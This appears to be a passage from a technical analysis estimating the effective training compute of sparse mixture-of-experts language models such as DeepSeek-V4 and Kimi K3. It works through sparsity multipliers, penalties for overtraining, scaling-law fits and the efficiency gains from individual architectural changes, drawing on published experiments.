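Abnar and colleagues report losses but do not state a compute multiplier. Nesov estimates one from a graph in their appendix, which shows the best loss at each level of sparsity, with one curve for each compute budget. The multiplier is how many times more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a sparse model. Nesov gets about 3 when one in 8 experts is active and 6 to 7 when one in 32 is active. Between those points, each doubling of the ratio of total to active experts adds about 1.5 to the multiplier.

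The paper also contains a formula that allows a check on this reading. It extends the Chinchilla scaling law with two terms for sparsity:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

Here N is total parameters, D is training tokens, and the other letters except S are fitted constants. With the published constants and a dense model trained with 1e21 FLOP, solving for equal loss gives a multiplier of just under 4 when one expert in 8 is active and about 7 when one in 32 is active. Nesov's figures are therefore slightly low for these data.

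### Sparsity saves compute but not data

Nesov applies the larger multiplier to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens with close to 4e25 FLOP. A sparse model that uses one expert in 32 should reach the same loss with a sixth of that compute, about 6e24 FLOP. If the best number of tokens per active parameter were the same as for a dense model, parameters and tokens would each shrink by a factor of 2.45, the square root of 6, to 165 billion active parameters and 6 trillion tokens.

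The compute-optimal sparse model has fewer active parameters and more training tokens than the dense one. At this sparsity, both again shift by a factor of about 2.5, which brings active parameters down to about 67 billion and tokens back up to 15 trillion. Nesov rounds this to 70 billion active parameters and about 2 trillion total parameters. The sparse model matches Llama with a sixth of the compute but needs the same number of training tokens.

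The two factors need not cancel exactly. Suppose that, at equal compute, the sparse optimum has r times fewer active parameters and r times as many tokens as the dense one, and that the compute multiplier is m. Dividing the sparse model's compute by m divides its tokens by √m. It then needs r/√m times as much text as the dense model, so the two need the same amount when m = r². In the table above, r is 2.9/1.3 at 95 per cent sparsity, so r² is 5.0. Interpolating between Nesov's figures also gives a multiplier of 5 for one expert in 20.

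Sparsity therefore doesn't reduce the amount of text a developer needs, but it can still help one who is short of text and has compute to spare. Meta could have kept about 400 billion active parameters, added several trillion inactive ones and trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. That model would probably have had a lower loss than Llama for about the same FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 also uses one routed expert in 32 and is close to Nesov's hypothetical model, though it has about half as many active parameters. With a multiplier of 6, its 3.3e24 FLOP is equivalent to 2.0e25 FLOP of dense training, about half of what Llama used. V3 came within 0.006 of Llama's loss on DeepSeek's test, so sparsity probably explains most of the compute saving, and other improvements or the difference in training text explain the rest.

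### What other experiments found

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work on the Ling models at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured the same multiplier directly in *Towards Greater Leverage* and called it "efficiency leverage". They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. At every budget they tested, up to 3e20 FLOP, the lowest loss came from the sparsest design, which used 0.8 per cent of its experts.

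Their formula for the multiplier is

leverage = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), where α = a + d log C

Â is roughly the share of experts in use plus 0.016, a constant that makes the benefit level off at extreme sparsity. C is training compute. G is twice the width of the vector that represents a token, divided by the inner width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. The remaining letters are fitted constants. Using base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for G reproduces the published prediction of just over 7 at 1e22 FLOP. The formula can then be compared with Nesov's reading. With one expert in 32 in use, Â is 0.048. At 1e21 FLOP and a G of 12, the exponent is −0.57, and 0.048 raised to that power is 5.7. With one expert in 8 in use, the result is 3.1.

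These results almost exactly match Nesov's 3 and 6, but partly by luck. They use a G of 12, which is close to the best value Tian and colleagues found, whereas Abnar and colleagues used much larger experts. With a G of 2, which is still finer than Abnar and colleagues used, the formula gives only 2.5 and 4.2.

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction at a larger scale by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters, and the sparse one, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion, of which 0.85 billion were active. By the 6ND rule, the dense model took 3.7e22 FLOP to train and the sparse one 5e21, a ratio of about 7. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on a large set of tests, against 44.0 for the dense one. This is the largest direct comparison among the studies here, and it is consistent with the point about data,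 since both models saw the same text.

The team's fitted rules for the best split between model size and training text support that point more directly. At 1e21 FLOP, the rule for dense models gives about 63 billion tokens. For a sparse model that uses 7.8 per cent of its experts and has a G of 2, the team's leverage formula gives a compute multiplier of 3. At a third of the dense model's compute, the rule for sparse models gives 61 billion tokens, almost the same amount.

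*Kimi K2* reports smaller gains. In its experiments, every model used eight routed experts and one shared expert, while the total number of routed experts varied. At a validation loss of 1.5, using one expert in 48 reduced FLOP by a factor of 1.69 relative to one in 8, 1.39 relative to one in 16 and 1.15 relative to one in 32. Going from one in 8 to one in 32 therefore saved a factor of 1.69/1.15, or 1.47, where Nesov's reading implies 2. The comparison included no dense model, so it doesn't give a full multiplier over dense training. Multiplying Nesov's factor of 3 for the step from dense to one in 8 by the 1.47 from *Kimi K2* would give 4.4 at one in 32.

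The two studies trained on different data, and Kimi used a newer optimiser called Muon. Kimi also describes holding the number of active parameters fixed while adding experts. If that applied at each compute budget, the sparser models could not shift towards fewer active parameters and more tokens, and would lose some of their advantage. The Kimi figures are useful for comparisons with proprietary models, which are probably sparse too. Against a competitor that already uses one expert in 8, a design with one in 48 would have a compute advantage of 1.69 times by Kimi's measurements and about 2.3 times by Nesov's reading, far less than the 6 or 7 times it has over a dense model.

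The lowest estimate comes from a stricter test. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse and dense models with the same total parameters, training compute and data. Among models with 2 billion parameters trained on 9.1e20 FLOP, the best sparse design used about 20 per cent of its parameters for each token. Its loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's, but 0.0049 higher than that of a second dense model trained with 1.8 times as much compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a multiplier of about 1.4.

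The sparse model in this test had no extra capacity. It had 2 billion parameters in total and used only a fifth of them at a time. That is a fair comparison for a developer limited by memory, but V4-Pro and K3 are several times larger in total than any dense model their developers could have trained with the same FLOP and tokens. The result is therefore compatible with a multiplier of 6. It also agrees with Abnar and colleagues' finding that too much sparsity raised the loss at a fixed total size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) derives the best share of parameters to activate for a given total size, and finds that this share falls as models grow. Li and colleagues found the same best share, 20 per cent, at 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, though that is a narrow range.

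They also criticise the models in *Parameters vs FLOPs* as undertrained. This is true by their own standard of at least 20 tokens per total parameter, since the best model at 95 per cent sparsity had about six. But the equal-compute experiments were designed to find the lowest loss achievable with a given compute budget, and models with more tokens per parameter did worse. The criticism matters more for conclusions about the best sparsity at a fixed size, where some of the models were much too large for their compute budgets.

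The sparse models in the strict test needed about 4.6 times as many tokens as the equal-compute dense model. To equalise the data, Li and colleagues trained the sparse models on the smaller dataset several times. The loss got only slightly worse, and the sparse models kept their lead. Repeating the data did more harm to knowledge, as measured by MMLU. After fine-tuning, the best 7-billion-parameter sparse model scored 32.9 with fresh data and 24.6 with repeated data, which is about the score for guessing among four answers.

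| Source | Sparse design | Compared with | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues, read by Nesov | 1 expert in 8 | dense, any total size | about 3 |
| Abnar and colleagues, read by Nesov | 1 expert in 32 | dense, any total size | 6 to 7 |
| Tian and colleagues | 3.4% of experts | dense, same tokens | about 7 |
| *Kimi K2* | 1 expert in 48 | 1 expert in 8 | 1.69 |
| Li and colleagues | 20% of parameters | dense, same total size | about 1.4 |

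An older disagreement also came from what the researchers held constant. In 2022 Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of sparse models shrinks as models grow. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to training all the models on one fixed dataset, which gave the dense models enough text but left the sparse models, which do best with more tokens, undertrained.

### Expert ratio and parameter ratio

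Kimi K3 uses one in 56 of its routed experts for each token, but it has only 27 times as many total parameters as active ones, because a large part of the network runs for every token. Treating "sparsity 56" as the ratio of total to active parameters would give K3 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true number.

The multipliers above apply to a given expert ratio only in models built like the ones in the experiments. In Abnar and colleagues' tests, the model that used one expert in 20 had a parameter ratio of 16, about 0.8 times its expert ratio. K3's parameter ratio is only about half its expert ratio, so the expert ratio overstates how sparse K3 is compared with the test models.

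One way to correct for this is to divide a model's parameter ratio by 0.8, which gives the expert ratio of a test model with the same parameter ratio. For K3 the result is 34. The table applies Nesov's reading to both versions, using the rule that each doubling adds about 1.5.

| Model | Expert ratio | Parameter ratio | Multiplier from expert ratio | Multiplier from parameter ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
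| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 18 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 32 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 | 33 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 27 | 7.2 | 6.1 |

The choice of sparsity measure changes the multiplier by at most 20 per cent, but it matters more when comparing models. K3 is sparser than K2 only when sparsity is measured by expert ratio, so greater sparsity explains at most a small part of the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Kimi claims for K3 over K2.

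### Memory, communication and utilisation

A multiplier based on FLOP leaves out many of sparsity's drawbacks. The most obvious is the extra memory it requires, because a developer has to store all the experts, including the idle ones. At two bytes per parameter, K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes and fill 32 Nvidia B200 chips. A dense model with K3's active parameter count would fit on two. Training takes several times more memory because it also requires storing the adjustments to each parameter.

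Moving tokens between the chips that hold different experts also takes time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that spreading experts across chips helped within one eight-chip server, where connections are fast, but slowed training beyond that.

Sparse models also split the work into small multiplications, and chips are most efficient at large ones. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time, a dense layer handles all of them in one large multiplication. A sparse layer that uses one in 32 of its experts for each token gives each expert 256 tokens on average. According to Sarkar and colleagues, an estimate that treats these small multiplications as one large one can overstate the chips' efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

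The three Amazon researchers looked for the design with the lowest loss for a given number of chip-hours. They trained about 150 sparse models and confirmed that loss at equal FLOP falls with sparsity up to the highest level they tested, where about 98 per cent of parameters were idle. They then combined these results with a model of how fast each design runs on real hardware. On 512 B200 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest. When speed was taken into account, the best designs had about 92 to 96 per cent of their parameters idle, or parameter ratios of 12 to 27. K3 is at the upper end of that range, and V4-Pro and K2 are somewhat above it.

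The speed penalties are predictions, and a test on real training runs suggests that they may be too large. Two runs used models with the same number of active parameters and the same expert size, but one had 128 experts per layer and the other had 32. The hardware model predicted that the sparser one would run 1.56 times slower per FLOP, but it ran 1.08 times slower. The best design also depends on the hardware and software, and Sarkar and colleagues tested only one kind of server.

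DeepSeek seems to have kept the penalty small. Its utilisation for V3 was only slightly below Meta's for the dense Llama, although DeepSeek relied on faster 8-bit arithmetic to achieve this. Lower utilisation doesn't affect effective compute, which measures FLOP rather than the time they take. It does matter for estimating FLOP from chip-hours or working out how much money a sparse model saves.

### Different results at the same loss

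A multiplier based on loss carries over to other abilities only if sparse and dense models with the same loss are equally good at them. Abnar and colleagues found that this was true in most of their tests, including common sense, language understanding and factual knowledge. The exception was reading comprehension, where the sparser models did worse on SQuAD and CoQA than dense models with the same loss. The researchers suggest that such tasks depend more on computation per token, which is lower in sparse models.

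Later results are mixed. Ling-mini-beta did slightly better than its dense counterpart on RACE, another test of reading comprehension. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0, by far its worst result in the comparison, but it led by 16 points on one programming test. In the strict comparison by Li and colleagues, the best 7-billion-parameter sparse model, after fine-tuning, beat a dense one trained with 1.9 times as much compute on 12 of 16 tests, including BIG-Bench Hard. Sparse models that activated a much smaller share of their parameters lagged in mathematics.

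If too little computation per token is the problem, a model could make up for it by writing out more steps before it answers. Abnar and colleagues tested this with Alibaba's existing Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The sparse model, with 2.7 billion active parameters, gained 0.8 percentage points in accuracy for each additional word in its answers. Dense models with 1.8 billion and 4 billion parameters gained 0.4 and 0.6. The study included only one sparse model, and its 14 billion total parameters may explain the result as well as its sparsity does. But current models routinely reason at length, so a weakness in short answers may matter less for them.

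### From 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP

The experiments behind the figures of 3 and 6 stopped at 1e21 FLOP, and the largest runs did not include the models with 98 per cent sparsity. V4-Pro used about 11,000 times that much compute, and K3 perhaps 20,000 times. Even Ling-mini-beta used only about a two-thousandth of V4-Pro's compute. Applying a multiplier of 6 to V4-Pro or K3 assumes that the multiplier stays constant over four orders of magnitude of compute.

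Tian and colleagues found that the compute multiplier from sparsity grows with training compute. For a model that activates one expert in 32, their formula gives a multiplier of 5.7 at 1e21 FLOP and about 14 at 1e25. They fitted the formula to runs of at most 3e20 FLOP, so the 1e25 figure is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 30,000 in compute.

The scaling laws for loss don't establish whether the multiplier keeps growing with scale. Sarkar and colleagues fitted nearly the same formula as *Parameters vs FLOPs*, but their constants in the sparsity term have the opposite signs. With the constants from *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a sparse model with unlimited size and data reaches a lower loss than any dense model can, so the multiplier would grow without limit. With the constants from Sarkar and colleagues, the dense model eventually reaches a lower loss. Both formulas fit their own experiments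 well, but several of the constants can shift together with little effect on the fit, so neither formula is reliable this far beyond the data.

For V4-Pro and K3, a reasonable central estimate of the compute multiplier is 6, relative to a dense model trained on a suitable number of tokens. Nesov's and Kimi's measurements combined support a multiplier as low as about 4, and the Ling formula supports one as high as 14.

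## Correcting for overtraining

The sparsity multiplier of 6 applies to models trained on the best amount of text for their compute budget. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have trained on more than that, so their models have somewhat less effective compute than sparsity alone suggests.

Overtraining uses extra training compute to produce a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Confusingly, people often present this as a gain in efficiency, because small models trained on huge amounts of text are very good for their size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter instead of the usual 20. A larger model trained on much less text would have reached the same loss with far fewer training FLOP, but it would have taken more compute to run. A small model also saves compute in reinforcement learning, where it has to write large numbers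 of trial answers.

### Deriving the penalty

The scaling law gives the size of the penalty. If the exponents for parameters and data have the same value, a, then the two penalties in the formula, A/N^a and B/D^a, both equal the same amount, P, when training is compute-optimal.

Now keep the compute fixed and multiply the number of tokens per parameter by r. Since N × D has to stay the same, N shrinks by a factor of √r and D grows by √r. The penalty for limited parameters rises and the penalty for limited data falls:

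P × r^(a/2) + P × r^(−a/2) = 2P × cosh((a/2) ln r)

The function cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). It equals 1 when x is 0 and grows in both directions, so any departure from the optimum raises the loss.

The last step converts the higher loss into compute. Along the compute-optimal path, N and D both grow with the square root of compute C, so the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^(−a/2). A compute-optimal run could therefore match the overtrained model with only this share of its compute:

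share = cosh((a/2) ln r)^(−2/a)

If a = 0.36, which is close to the exponents in the replication *Chinchilla Scaling*, and r = 10, then (a/2) ln r is 0.414 and its cosh is 1.087, so the reducible loss is 8.7 per cent higher than it could be. Raising 1.087 to the power −5.56 gives 0.63, so the model's effective compute is 63 per cent of its actual compute. The share is 90 per cent at r = 3 and 37 per cent at r = 30. Mild overtraining wastes little compute because the loss curve is flat near its lowest point. The formula is symmetric, so training at a tenth of the optimal ratio wastes as much compute as training at ten times the optimal ratio.

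For Llama 3 8B, r is 95 and the share is 0.18. By this estimate, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 670 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would have needed four times as much compute to process each token.

### How the penalty changes with the exponents

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted two formulas to two sets of training runs: a public set called Farseer, with 404 runs, and 134 runs of their own at Meta. One formula is the scaling law used above, which adds the two penalties. The other raises their sum to a fitted power, k:

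L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is below 1, extra parameters reduce loss more if the model is also trained on more text. Two runs still have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the share formula holds and only its exponents change. The table uses the average of the two exponents from each fit. Using them separately changes the results at r = 10 by less than 0.02.

| Fit | Average exponent | Share at r = 3 | Share at r = 10 | Share at r = 30 |
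|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, plain sum | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, plain sum | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, with k | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Siems and colleagues, Kimi Delta Attention, with k | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, with k | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of data. On the Meta runs, the plain sum gives a share of 0.66 at r = 10, and the version with k gives 0.44. The version with k deserves more weight because the plain sum mispredicts the loss of models trained on unusually small or large amounts of text. For runs with more data than the fitted runs, adding k reduced the average error from 1.44 to 0.58 per cent on the Meta runs and from 1.98 to 0.88 per cent on Farseer. But on the original Chinchilla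 measurements and a set of models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, so the plain sum was nearly right.

The fourth row comes from *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), which studies the attention layer that Moonshot uses in most of K3. The paper also reports the loss of every run, so the penalty can be checked directly. An ordinary transformer with 302 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens with 9.1e19 FLOP, reached a loss of 2.416. A transformer with 588 million parameters reached 2.435 when trained on 12 billion tokens and 2.381 when trained on 20 billion. Interpolation between these two runs suggests that the larger model would have matched the smaller one at about 5.0e19 FLOP, or 56 per cent of the compute. The paper's fitted formula for this transformer puts the optimum near 13 tokens per parameter, so r is also about 13 for the smaller model, and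 the share formula gives 0.54. Some agreement is expected because the exponents come from the same runs, but the result shows that the penalty is real and about as large as the formula implies.

Overtraining can also reduce the gain from a better architecture. At 47 million parameters, Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by 0.060 with 6 billion training tokens but only by 0.030 with 50 billion, which is more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. At 1.7 billion parameters, where 50 billion tokens is not excessive, the advantage barely changed.

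### How overtrained the open-weight models are

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, Kimi K2 on 484 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 673. At a ratio of 400, the compute used for V4-Pro could have trained a model with about 64 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, instead of 49 billion on 33 trillion. K3's ratio is unknown, but its estimated training compute of 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP implies about 150 to 460 tokens per active parameter.

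All these numbers are far above the usual optimum for dense models, which is 20 to 40 tokens per parameter (Llama 3.1 405B trained on 39). The optimum is higher for a sparse model, which does best with fewer active parameters and more text. If it rises sixfold, as it does for a model that uses one expert in 32, it lies between 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. The table shows the share of each model's compute that remains after correcting for overtraining, with a = 0.36.

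| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Share if the optimum is 20 | Share if it is 120 | Share if it is 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 248 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2 | 484 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 673 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,460 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The correction for overtraining has to start from the sparse optimum, because the multiplier of 6 compares a sparse model at its own optimum with a dense model at its own. Overtraining probably lowers V4-Pro's effective compute by between a tenth and a quarter, but using the dense optimum would wrongly cut it by almost two thirds. For V3, the correction lowers effective compute from 2.0e25 FLOP to between 1.7e25 and 1.9e25.

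V4-Flash is the only model in the table with a severe overtraining penalty. Its training took about 2.5e24 FLOP, less than V3's. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the pretrained Flash beats the pretrained DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. Improvements elsewhere in the recipe must have more than made up for the overtraining.

The position of the sparse optimum is the largest uncertainty in these shares. Sarkar and colleagues found the same shift towards fewer active parameters as sparsity rises, but none of their training runs went beyond 70 tokens per active parameter. The optimum may also move with scale. In the fits by Videau and colleagues, the best ratio falls with compute on Farseer but rises with compute on the Meta runs. At the scale of frontier training, their two formulas give ratios that differ by a factor of up to 100. These fits were not to mixture-of-experts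 models, but they show that small experiments can establish little about the best ratio at 1e25 FLOP.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters for loss may also differ from the best ratio for a particular ability. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning performance peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, apparently counting total parameters. Tasks that depend on memorised facts benefited from more parameters instead. V3 has 22 tokens per total parameter, V4-Pro 21 and K2 15, so none of the three is clearly overtrained for reasoning by that measure.

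### When overtraining pays

Developers accept the penalty because training is only part of a model's lifetime cost. SK Telecom says so openly in the *A.X K2 Technical Report*: it gave inference throughput priority over strictly compute-optimal training. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token a model reads or writes, the total is

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model processes for users. To match the loss of a compute-optimal model, an overtrained one needs 1/share times as much training compute, but it has fewer active parameters by a factor of √(r × share).

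For example, suppose the compute-optimal design for a certain loss has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 12 trillion tokens, or 120 per parameter. The table compares it with three overtrained designs that reach the same loss, again with a = 0.36. The last three columns give lifetime compute in FLOP.

| Design | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | 10 trillion tokens served | 100 trillion served | 1,000 trillion served |
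|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2e24 | 9.2e24 | 2.7e25 | 2.1e26 |
| r = 3 | 61 billion | 22 trillion | 8.0e24 | 9.2e24 | 2.0e25 | 1.3e26 |
| r = 10 | 40 billion | 48 trillion | 1.1e25 | 1.2e25 | 1.9e25 | 9.1e25 |
| r = 30 | 30 billion | 107 trillion | 1.9e25 | 2.0e25 | 2.5e25 | 7.9e25 |

Overtraining by a factor of 3 saves compute overall once the model has served about 10 trillion tokens. Going from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 is worthwhile only above about 80 trillion tokens, which a service with 10 million users, each using 100,000 tokens a day, would reach in under three months. The real break-even points probably come earlier, because a FLOP costs more in inference than in training.

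The calculation treats every answer as a single attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, that can try a problem several times. Each model had the same compute budget per problem, so smaller models got more attempts. Among models trained with 2.56e19 FLOP, the best overtrained one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. It could make 27 attempts and solved 49.9 per cent of the problems. The best model near the usual optimum had 455 million parameters, could make two attempts and solved 27.3 per cent. The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks.

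This result favours small models, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. That is realistic for code that a program can test, but much less so for an essay or a medical question, where someone has to recognise the right answer. The models were also tiny, and many scores were below 10 per cent.

### Fine-tuning and compression

An overtrained model may also be harder to adapt afterwards. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three of the tasks, the best amount of overtraining fell somewhat but stayed above the usual optimum. They connect the drop with an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model still scored 66.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, against 57.6 per cent for the best of the others.

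Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions is a much milder test than the post-training of V4-Pro or K3. If heavy overtraining weakens the effect of reinforcement learning, a penalty calculated from pretraining loss would be too small. V4-Flash's results suggest that this problem is manageable. With a larger reasoning budget, it performed comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, although it trailed on knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

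Overtraining could also make a model harder to compress by storing each parameter in fewer bits, because a model that stores more information in each parameter should lose more when those parameters are rounded. But SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 stays within one point of its 8-bit accuracy when served in a 4-bit format, and credits an architectural change that suppresses extreme values. DeepSeek prepared V4 for 4-bit expert weights during post-training. Neither developer compared models with different amounts of training text, so these cases show only that overtrained models can be compressed well with some preparation.

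### Repeated and scarce text

Overtraining requires more text. In the example above, the design with r = 10 needs four times as much as the optimal one, and the design with r = 30 needs nine times as much. The additional text also tends to be worse. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 8.2 trillion of about 16.2 trillion available tokens, because its compute budget could not cover more and it wanted the most useful ones. A developer that trains for longer has to accept documents it would otherwise reject, or repeat the good ones.

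The usual scaling law can't describe repetition, since it has only one number for data. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separates the unique tokens, D, from the total number of tokens the model sees, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = p/N^α + q/T^β + s × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The first two terms of h are the familiar penalties for too few parameters and too little training. The third is for overfitting, when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text instead of general patterns. More passes through the same text reduce the second term but leave the third unchanged. If data is free, the formula gives the usual optimum. As data becomes more expensive, the optimum shifts towards less text and more passes through it.

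Repetition may be a worse way to overtrain than this suggests, because the second term counts a repeated token as much as a new one. If repeated tokens are worth less, small models are affected most, since they make the most passes over the data at a given compute budget. The optimum would then move towards larger models. Loss may also understate the damage, since Li and colleagues found that repetition hurt MMLU scores far more than loss.

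Text scarcity becomes more serious as training runs grow. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the optimal amount of text is 14 trillion tokens for a run of 1e25 FLOP, 45 trillion for 1e26 and 140 trillion for 1e27. Overtraining by a factor of 5 raises the amount for the 1e27 run to more than 300 trillion. V4-Pro could be overtrained because its compute budget was near the low end of this range.

A proprietary developer with a hundred times the compute may instead train on too few tokens per parameter. If it spent 1e27 FLOP on only 50 trillion tokens, the model would have 3.3 trillion active parameters and 15 tokens for each, an eighth of the assumed optimum. The share formula then gives 0.68, a larger reduction than V4-Pro's, and the model would be very expensive to serve. Correcting for training away from the optimum can therefore lower effective compute for both open-weight and proprietary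 models, but outsiders can estimate the correction only for models with published token counts.

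## Counting gains from optimisers, architecture, number formats and data

Newer recipes differ from older ones in sparsity and the amount of training text, but also in how the network passes information between tokens and layers, how training adjusts the parameters, and which text the model learns from. Moonshot credits a bundle of such changes with making Kimi K3's recipe 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Separate tests of individual changes usually give multipliers of only about 1.1 to 1.4.

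### Measuring a multiplier with a ladder of small models

Developers measure the gain from a change by training two series of small models of increasing size, one with the old recipe and one with the new, because training a frontier model twice would cost too much. They plot loss against compute for each series. The multiplier is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a chosen loss, divided by the compute the new recipe needs.

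*Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) applies this method to a design that widens the channel carrying information from layer to layer. The ladder has five model sizes, from 70 million to 626 million parameters. The new design adds some parameters, so the compute count includes their cost. Each recipe then gets a curve of the form

L = L∞ + A × (C/C₀)^(−α)

L∞ plays the same part as E in the scaling law, and all the recipes share one value, 2.101. C₀ is a reference amount of 1e20 FLOP, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each recipe. Solving for C gives the compute a recipe needs to reach a given loss:

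C(L) = C₀ × (A / (L − L∞))^(1/α)

At a loss of 3.00, the old recipe's C is 1.30 times the new one's, so the multiplier is 1.30.

The same calculation works for Attention Residuals, one of the changes in K3. jiufengblog's *Attention Residuals* lists the fitted loss curves as 1.891 × C^(−0.057) for the baseline and 1.870 × C^(−0.058) for the version that K3 uses, where C is compute in units of 8.64e19 FLOP. At C = 5.6, or 4.8e20 FLOP, the baseline has a loss of 1.714 and the new design 1.692. The baseline would need C = 7.0 to reach 1.692, which is 1.25 times as much compute.

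A 1.3 per cent difference in loss thus corresponds to a 25 per cent difference in compute. Because the curves are so flat, a 1 per cent error in one of the losses would shift the multiplier by almost a fifth.

Extrapolation makes this worse. K3 used roughly 40,000 times as much compute as the point in the example. Extending the two curves that far raises the multiplier to 1.5, but if both exponents were 0.057, it would stay at 1.22. The full version of Attention Residuals, which needs more resources than the approximation, has a fitted curve of 1.865 × C^(−0.057). Beyond about 1.3e21 FLOP, the formulas imply that the approximation beats the full version, which is implausible. The third decimal place of the exponent is therefore unreliable, but the multiplier at K3's scale depends on it.

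### Where K3's factor of 2.5 comes from

According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the factor of 2.5 means that K2's recipe needs about 2.5 times as many FLOP as K3's to reach the same loss on held-out validation data. If that ratio held at full scale, a K3 run of 2e25 FLOP would match a 5e25 FLOP run with K2's recipe.

Kimi gives a single figure for all the changes together. The table lists them with the results of separate tests.

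| Change | Difference from K2 | Result of a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | A fixed-size memory replaces full attention in about three of every four layers | Multiplier of about 1.16 |
| Attention Residuals | Each layer chooses how much to take from earlier layers | Multiplier of 1.25 |
| Stable LatentMoE | More routed experts, each working on a compressed vector | Better accuracy per FLOP |
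| Retuned settings | New batch size, learning rate, model shape and tokens per parameter | No separate multiplier |
| Data | New data recipe, datasets unreleased | No separate multiplier |

Kimi Delta Attention stores associations between keys and values, which are vectors computed from each token. When a new token arrives, the layer looks up what its memory already returns for that token's key and writes only the correction needed to return the new value. Old entries fade at rates that the model controls. For *Kimi Linear*, its 2025 paper on this layer, Moonshot trained models of five sizes. It tuned the settings for the full-attention baseline at each size and reused them for the new design, so the multiplier of 1.16 is probably conservative. In a larger test, Moonshot trained models with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The new design scored 51.0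 on MMLU-Pro against 47.2 for full attention, but the two tied on MATH.

Attention Residuals change how layers share information. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, in which all earlier layers have equal weight. The sum grows with depth and dilutes the contribution of each layer. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team replaces it with a weighted sum:

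input to layer l = Σ α(i→l) × v(i)

Here v(i) is the output of earlier layer i, and the weights α add up to one. Each layer learns one vector and compares it with the earlier outputs to set the weights. Keeping every layer's output adds a lot of overhead when a model runs across many chips, so K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and mostly applies the weights to block totals.

Other researchers have tested this change, with mixed results. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) found an average multiplier of 1.35 over four model sizes, slightly more than Moonshot's figure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another sparse model, reports a loss reduction of about 0.017 for models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, and a gain of 4.9 points on English school mathematics. But in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model did worse with the change,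 with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rising from 17.43 to 18.58. That run covered only about 1.3 billion tokens, or one for every six parameters, so it is weak evidence about fully trained models.

A more relevant concern is that *DepthBench* (2026) found the block version stopped benefiting from added depth in models of 16 to 32 layers when the number of blocks was fixed at eight, as in K3. K3 is almost three times as deep as the largest of these models, so its gain could be smaller than 1.25.

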